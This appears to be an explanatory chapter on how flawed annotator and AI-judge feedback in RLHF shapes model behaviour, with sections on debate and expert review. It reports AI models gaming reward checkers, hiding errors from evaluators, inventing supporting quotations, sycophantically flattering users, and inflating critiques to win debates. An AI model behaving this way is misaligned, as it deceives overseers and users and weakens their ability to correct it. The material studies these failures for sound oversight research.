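The annotators in this example make two kinds of mistakes. When they choose between confident answers without checking them, their mistakes are random because their approval doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. When they compare a confident answer with one that admits not knowing, they all tend to prefer the confident one.

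Random mistakes mainly weaken the training signal. Let $\rho^+$ be the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that annotators reject. A correct answer earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use this quantity to compare 58 studies of training with imperfect automatic checkers. When $J$ is positive, training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. When $J$ is zero, the training signal carries no information about correctness, and when $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers. In the example, $\rho^+$ is $0.8(1-v)$ and $\rho^-$ is $0.2(1-v)$, so $J$ equals $v$. If a fifth of claims are checked, the signal has a fifth of its full strength but still favours correct answers, and a developer can partly make up for the weaker signal with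 more data.

More data doesn't help when annotators share a preference for confidence, because the chatbot learns the preference sooner. It can satisfy that preference by sounding confident every time, but it can't exploit random errors in the same way because it can't predict which answers a careless annotator will approve by accident.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting mistakes in the program that marked a model's arithmetic. The models had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the program made random mistakes at rates of 20% or 50%, training mostly took longer but reached a similar level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word and stopped improving too early. When the trigger word was "python", the models began to write what looked like computer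 code, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. Training could collapse even when the program accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the model then learned to produce the kind of wrong answer the program accepted. A low false positive rate in an audit before training is therefore only weak evidence that the annotators' judgements are safe to train on.

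Random errors can do harm too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and one model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. A different model collapsed with 30% reversed. All these checkers were programs or AI models, and it is probably harder for a model to reliably trigger mistakes that human annotators share than to produce a single word. Reliability matters because the models in Egashira and colleagues' setup did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time.

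### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result about people who judge an AI system's work from incomplete information. Let $s$ be everything that happened while the system did its task, $O(s)$ the part that the evaluator sees and $G(s)$ how good the outcome really was. The evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what probably happened, given what they saw, and judges by the average value under that belief:

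$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator as if they had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, how good the work looks, and trains the system to maximise that. The evaluator can make two kinds of error:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

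The first is overestimation and the second is underestimation. A *policy* is a way of behaving, and each policy has an average for both errors, as well as an average real value $J$ and an average apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$. (This $J$ is unrelated to Gupta and Joshi's.) Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is really best:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The evaluator overestimates the policy by more than they overestimate the best one, and it looks better to them.
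- **Overjustification.** The evaluator underestimates the policy by less than they underestimate the best one, but it is really worse, because the system has given something up to make a good impression.

They prove that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't really the best, and the best policy isn't one that RLHF favours, then the favoured policy shows at least one of the two failures. The argument is short. Apparent value minus real value equals overestimation minus underestimation, so on average

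$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The favoured policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual performance is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the favoured policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

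The researchers illustrate both with an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. In the first example, the assistant can attempt a difficult installation and hide any error messages. If the person sees no message, they can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If they don't suspect hidden failures enough, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. A chatbot that confidently gives 1957 for the Bosphorus bridge resembles this assistant. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can print a long log that the person would rather not read. If the person is too suspicious of silence, RLHF trains the assistant to print the log anyway. This resembles a chatbot that pads a simple answer with evidence nobody asked for.

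"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, and the definition doesn't require the system to intend anything.

The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their beliefs. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less rational than this, but don't expect this to reduce the problem. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which matters more in practice. The theorem describes the highest-scoring policy, and training may stop well short of that policy if it is brief or includes a drift penalty. The theorem also gives no estimate of how large either failure will be.

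A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believe could correct for what they can't see by including those beliefs in the formula. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of the installation examples, and the assistant learned the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases, and no amount of feedback can show how much the evaluator would mind the hiding.

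An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaves would make no error on average, even without seeing anything. In the guessing example, such annotators would approve only 30% of unchecked claims, because only 30% of the guesses are right. Guessing would then earn 0.3, less than admitting ignorance. But if they were equally suspicious on questions the chatbot could answer, a correct answer would earn less than an admission unless they checked at least about 29% of claims. Annotators therefore need to know where the chatbot is unreliable, rather than distrust it in general.

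### An experiment with human evaluators

The theorem doesn't show that RLHF misleads people in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the first task, the model answered questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The reference labels came from groups of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. The researchers trained Llama 2, a small open-weight model, with two reward models in turn. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena votes.

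The second task was to write a program that solved a given problem. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. People typically tried two or three simple test cases, and the researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

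New evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing which version of the model had written each answer. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages. They could consult the passage but had three minutes, though reading all of it would take perhaps fifteen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and a tool to run them.

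| | Passages, reward from judgements of arguments | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, reward from two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

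Training barely increased the share of correct answers, but people approved more answers. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on programs. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model missed. After the model was trained with the first reward model, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

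Carelessness doesn't explain this well. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. A few gullible people don't explain the result either, because the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup.

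Wen and colleagues also compared the answers of the original and trained models. Both invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model made up statistics and quotations that supported its choice. The trained model also argued consistently for one option, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for. One of its wrong programs passed all the tests that its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but evaluators could easily find the mistake.

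As a control, the researchers trained the model with a reward for being correct. Its accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training algorithm alone, caused the problem.

### The critique and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (December 2025) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found two serious problems in the passage task.

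The reward model scored the question, the options and the argument without receiving the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The code also cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model being trained received only the beginning. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 88% lacked the information needed to answer the questions. On those questions, the model could only guess and then defend its guess. When the critics ran the original code, the model learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

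The critics then repeated the training using rewards derived from Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The missing text explained only part of the difference. When the critics ran the original code, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy still stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions had removed the decline, and the critics didn't test which.

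Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study. Their improved model still answered 28% of questions incorrectly, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those answers. A model's remaining mistakes can become more convincing even as it becomes more accurate, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show whether evaluators would be misled. They also tested only one of the two reward models for passages and examined the programming task only briefly. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

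Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They wanted to imitate evaluators who lack the time to check a long text, and earlier experiments had also withheld the passage from the judges. They had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still consider the result unintended. They said that popular training software commonly truncates passages, but agreed that the leading AI companies can probably afford to train on longer texts.

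The reply's point about the reward model is reasonable, because a reward model without the passage behaves like annotators who check nothing, and developers do sometimes train on such judgements. But the paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning that the reward model lacked the passage, which many readers would have wanted to know. The judges in the earlier experiments also had help that this reward model did not, such as a tool that verified quotations.

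The truncation is harder to defend, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the full text it is being asked about. If the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can only make the answers more plausible. The passage experiments therefore test an extreme case, and their figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

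The human results are still valid measurements. People who could consult the passage accepted many more wrong answers after the model had trained on a reward that ignored the passage. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because its reward depended partly on whether the program worked and resembled the way people check programs, but that result comes from ten students and a small model from 2023. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

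### User feedback and the GPT-4o rollback

The best-known example from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. Users soon found that it flattered them. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

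The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI says several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, probably combined to cause the problem. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thinks the user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users can favour agreeable answers. It doesn't say how much of the change came from the buttons.

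The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users seemed to like it. Since approval from users had helped to train the model, their approval in the test was weak evidence that the training had gone well. A developer needs at least one test that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgement as the reward.

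The problem was probably worse in this case than in paid annotation, because people rate their own conversations, usually have a stake in what the chatbot tells them, and aren't paid to check anything. A person who asks whether to quit their job may give a thumbs-up to encouragement long before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

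It is also an imperfect example of a reward for plausible falsehoods, because OpenAI's account is about flattery and bad emotional support and doesn't report that the model stated more false facts. But the mechanism is similar, because the reward came from people who liked the answer and often couldn't tell whether it was good for them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if people's choices favour answers that match the user's premise, a reward model can learn that agreement is good in general, and training then increases agreement with false premises too.

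### Tests since then

Most of the newer experiments use AI judges, which are much cheaper than people and let researchers repeat the whole training process. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On political questions, it also raised the rate of unverified claims by 4.2% and the rate of *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements) by 4.1%.

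Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows the mechanism more clearly. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics, using rewards from a judge that was the same model and had no answer key. Zhou kept the model from reasoning step by step, which held its accuracy at about 20%. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy did not change. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose slightly.

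Other judges accepted the new mistakes too. Zhou assembled a panel from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges approved. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Zhou also proves that such panels don't solve the problem if every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. More plausible wrong answers are then at least as likely to pass as less plausible ones under any voting rule in which an extra approval never hurts an answer, including majority and unanimous votes. The same holds for a panel of people, to the extent that the same things look plausible to all of them. The proof doesn't cover the surprisingly popular method, which also uses people's predictions.

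The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy was 84% before training, and after training the judge accepted only about nine percentage points more answers than were correct. On a set of factual questions where the model was already right 89% of the time, approval was not inflated. Current commercial models are right far more often than this small one on most subjects, so their overall approval has little room to exceed their accuracy. The danger is greatest on subjects where they still make many mistakes, which are often the subjects that annotators know least about.

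*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports similar results with even smaller models. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed flat when the reward came from an AI judge, but rose by about five percentage points when the reward was for correct answers. In one case the stronger judge accepted a fluent solution that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A model with 0.5 billion parameters showed no clear improvement with either reward, so flat accuracy alone doesn't prove that a judge is at fault.

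Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model on number puzzles 20 times in the same way, rewarding it only for solving them. The runs solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. On average, that share fell slightly, from 68% before this training to 63% after it, though half of the runs ended above 68%. A developer who doesn't reward honesty about mistakes therefore can't count on it being consistent from one training run to the next.

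People did not supply the reward in any of these experiments, and the models are much weaker than current commercial ones. Repeating Wen and colleagues' study with a current model, complete texts and ordinary annotators would be more informative, but it would need many more questions. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, 250 questions yield only 12 or 13 wrong answers, too few to estimate a false positive rate. With 2,000 questions, each version of the model would give about 100 wrong answers, enough to detect a rise of 24 percentage points in that rate, but a rise of ten could still be chance. Researchers could save money by choosing subjects on which the model often fails, which is also where a reward for plausible falsehoods would do the most damage.

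## Helping or replacing the annotators

When lay annotators keep approving wrong answers, a developer can help them, hire experts or use another AI model to do the rating. The developer can also combine these options. For example, an AI model can rate every claim while people check only those it rates with low confidence, which costs far less than paying people to judge everything.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

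Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Lay raters from Prolific researched each sentence online and judged whether it was accurate, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The reference labels came from a separate pool of people trained in fact-checking, three of whom judged each sentence.

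The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict with reasons. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced this verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 remaining runs, the confidence was 61%.

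The routing rule uses only that number. If the number is above 62%, the AI's verdict stands; otherwise, the lay raters' majority verdict replaces it.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One lay rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of lay raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with lay raters deciding the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with search evidence for those lay raters | 91.3% |

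The rule sent 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the lay majority on 71.3%, so the switch produced a net gain of about 30 correct judgements. People were worse than the AI overall but better where its confidence was low, and a developer needs a reliable measure of that confidence to find those cases.

The rule does not catch the AI's confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, about 125 of which never reached a person. Even if raters had made no mistakes on the 280 sentences that did reach them, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

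### Why the majority did so poorly

The majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, which is surprisingly low given that individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The crowd performed like about two independent raters, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the raters' mistakes. At that correlation, even an unlimited crowd would be right only about 85% of the time, still less often than the AI.

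The estimate is shaky, though, because an appendix to the study gives 84.7% for the majority in what appears to be the same set of ratings. With that figure, the correlation would be nearer 0.15 and the most a large crowd could score would be about 93%, above the AI, so the discrepancy matters to anyone deciding whether to buy more ratings. The scoring may also have lowered the crowd's results, because the researchers counted a tied vote as "inaccurate" and an answer of "can't confidently assess" as wrong. Lay raters could also call a sentence "unsupported", which counted as "inaccurate". If many of them were stricter about evidence than the trained fact-checkers, the difference in standards would look like shared error.

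Still, a similar gap appeared in a later round. Individual accuracy had risen to 82.7%, so a majority vote of three raters would have been right 92% of the time if their errors were independent. It was right only 85.8% of the time, evidently because some sentences mislead most of the people who research them.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tried to make people better at judging the doubtful sentences. They compared unaided raters with groups who saw different parts of the AI's work, and split the results by whether the AI's verdict was right.

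| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.) Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. That loss is *over-reliance*, which means following an AI assistant's wrong verdict when the rater alone would have done better.

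Showing raters the AI's verdict alone did not significantly hurt their accuracy on the AI's mistakes, but adding reasoning or a confidence score did. A likely explanation is that reasons make a wrong verdict more convincing and give raters less cause to look for arguments on the other side. Warning raters that the AI could be wrong did not prevent the drop in accuracy, nor did offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right.

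Routing makes over-reliance more harmful. On sentences where an AI is right 88% of the time, the same gains and losses would raise a rater's accuracy by about 11 points on average, but a developer wouldn't need the rater there because the AI alone would do better. Raters see the sentences on which the AI is right only 60% of the time, where the gains and losses nearly cancel. Quotations are safer because they can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

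The benefit faded as raters gained experience. In the last round, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%, and the search evidence made no detectable difference. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. By then, raters may have learned to find the useful pages themselves, while the AI's verdicts on these sentences had not improved.

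This also makes the 91.3% in the first table harder to interpret. The raters behind that figure came from a pool that included people from earlier rounds, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. In the last round, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who had evidence, so much of the earlier gain may have come from practice. A developer who offers this kind of help should keep a small unaided group and compare it with the aided raters from time to time.

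### Two AI debaters and a lay judge

Another form of help is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which one is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more knowledgeable than their judges. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, and half the time that answer is false. Such an adviser is bad by design, so beating it is only modest evidence for debate. A better test is whether debate makes judges more accurate than they would be with no help.

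Early results were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for two competing answers, then counter-arguments, and found no benefit.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used longer exchanges about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Most of the judges and debaters were students on New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote from the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with a single human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and adviser, debate gave no advantage.

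Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on similar stories. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, up from 60% without help.

Later studies moved to factual claims about the world. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, and gave the AI debaters scientific sources to cite. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Their debaters were two copies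 of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Experiment | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% unaided, 78% with help | 60% unaided, 88% with help |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

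When the single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' study argued for a falsehood to judges who had started with the right answer, about half of them changed their minds. Among people with mainstream views, debate reduced the share of sessions in which a right answer became a wrong one from 22.9% to 8.6%.

The gain in the last row needs caution. The debate group started below 50%, so accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the arguments had merely confused everyone into guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points. Carro and colleagues found the rise statistically significant, but a developer couldn't use labels that are right 58% of the time without combining several of them.

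When the researchers grouped the judges' answers and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence after the debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in Koriat's deceptive quizzes. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

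### What verified quotations add

The largest gains came from experiments in which debaters could quote a source that the judge could not read. In Khan and colleagues' system, a tool marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story, so the judge could rely on those words even without being able to check the whole answer. With a single adviser, the judge sees only the passages that suit the adviser's case, but in a debate an opponent can quote the passages that the first debater left out.

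Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Its accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. It was highest when they could quote but not argue, which suggests that the arguments mostly helped the side defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept both arguments and quotations for the human judges because debates with both are easier to read.

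GPT-4's use of quotations may also explain why it did poorly as a debater in 2023. Michael and colleagues report that its debates contained only about a third as much newly quoted text per round as debates between people, and that 35% of what it quoted had already appeared. In the human debates that the judge got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence 46% of the time.

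A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the source. In a debate about the Bosphorus Bridge, two quotations from a reliable history would probably settle the date. If the tool accepted quotations from any website, the debater defending 1957 could quote a page that gives that wrong date.

Debate seems to help mainly by giving the judge missing information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of task, with AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. It clearly beat answering without help only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not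 at all.

That fits the result of a simple debate in the DeepMind study, where raters could already search the web. Jain and colleagues showed them two complete AI reports that reached opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of unaided raters, though the difference could be due to chance. The raters avoided over-relying on the AI, but they also ignored it when it was right. The researchers had not trained their model to argue both sides, and the two reports gave raters a lot to read.

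### Training models to win debates

Debate could matter more for training than for labelling. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, their AI judge became more accurate with two debaters and less accurate with one adviser. Training also selects for whatever persuades the judge, so adding an opponent might make that selection improve the judge's accuracy rather than reduce it.

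*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI judges on competition-style mathematics. One copy of a model wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Without the critic, the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training continued, and the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, about two percentage points higher than without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers.

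The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think debate training would probably produce this behaviour by default. The critic was not trained against human judges, but people also tend to trust longer explanations, so a developer who trained a critic against them would need similar limits and a separate measure of accuracy.

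### What experts add and how far they agree

Experts can judge claims that lay people could not settle however long they searched, as the gap between specialists and outsiders on GPQA showed. Experts' time is the main constraint. If an expert needed 15 minutes per sentence, all 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind study would take about 480 hours, while the 280 doubtful ones would take 70. Routing therefore saves more money when the reviewers are paid more. Some of that money should be spent on checking a random sample of the confident cases, since they contained over half of the AI's mistakes.

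Experts can also label just enough items to show whether an AI rater can be trusted. Unell and colleagues developed a method for choosing those items. Several AI models first score every item, which costs little. The method then draws 20 random subsets of the size the developer can afford to have labelled, and picks the one where the AI rater's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. Experts label only that subset. On average, this cut the number of labels needed for a given precision by about a third, and in one medical example it saved $1,042. The method estimates how closely the AI rater agrees with the experts overall, but does not identify the individual items it gets wrong.

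Experts often disagree, as the fact-checkers and physicians in earlier studies did. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured how much the wording of a task contributes to disagreement. The three, doctoral students trained in political science, independently applied written rules to texts from 14 published studies, with one yes-or-no question per study. They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which has the same scale as kappa but allows more than two annotators.

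The coders' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning but slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. They had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably agree more. In one study, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers rewrote the rule with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases.

A developer whose experts disagree should therefore check the instructions before hiring more experts. Doctors asked "Is this answer about the drug accurate?" must each decide whether a missing warning counts as an error. A rule on missing warnings removes that disagreement, though doctors can still disagree about the right dose when the evidence is unclear.

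### AI raters compared with crowds

Nakamura and colleagues also gave the same rules to 13 AI models and 165 crowd workers. On the seven tasks where the doctoral students agreed most, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at an average of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. The crowd saw only 20 texts per study, half chosen because the models disagreed about them most and half because the models disagreed about them least. The researchers compared all the groups on those same texts.

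This is a strong reason to use a good model instead of a crowd to sort texts under a written rule, but it is much weaker evidence about judging truth. An annotator can tell whether a speech mentions taxes from the speech and the rule alone, but needs outside facts to tell whether it gives the right tax rate. The DeepMind study is better evidence on judging truth, and its AI rater also beat the crowd, with the help of a search engine. That rater used a 2024 model, and with a current one there would probably be fewer sentences that lay people judge better.

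The models disagreed most on the texts that the students disagreed about, so disagreement between models is an easy way to find items for people to review. Agreement between them is less informative, since Kohli found that nine AI judges counted as only about two independent votes. If every model has learned the same false date for a bridge, none of them will flag it. An AI rater from the same family as the chatbot it marks may also share the chatbot's mistakes, so a developer should prefer a rater from a different family and let it search for sources.

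Asking copies of one model to confer can make their judgements worse. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a true belief and others a false one, then had them discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels that drew on several models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, and panels of seven became more accurate through discussion. Adding copies of the same model did not significantly help.

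### Claims that need no vote

If an AI model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small, well-tested program can check without any rater that each step follows from the ones before. The result of the check doesn't depend on how many people find the proof convincing or how elegantly it is explained. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem also passes the check. They may also want to judge whether the result is interesting or the explanation clear.

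Few claims in a chatbot's answer have a checker like this, so most developers will need several methods. The table lists a suggested starting method for each kind of claim. A developer should test the chosen method on a sample with reference labels before relying on it.

| Kind of claim | Who or what should judge it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A settled fact that a search can find, such as a bridge's opening date | An AI rater with search, and several lay raters for the cases where it is unsure | Confident mistakes that never reach a person |
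| A statement about a short text on the screen | Lay raters, one sentence at a time | Raters overlook a small error |
| A statement about a document too long to read | Lay raters with the relevant passages, or a debate with verified quotations | The passage that matters is missing |
| A claim about a new event | Lay raters who search separately, with experts checking a sample | Reliable reports don't exist yet |
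| A specialised claim, such as a drug dose | Experts, with an AI rater to help choose which claims they see first | Cost, and confident AI mistakes that experts never see |
| Whether a text fits a written category | AI models from several families, with people reviewing the texts that divide them | A vague rule |
| A mathematical proof in a formal language | A proof-checking program | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
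| Whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read | Lay raters | Developers mistake their approval for a verdict on truth |
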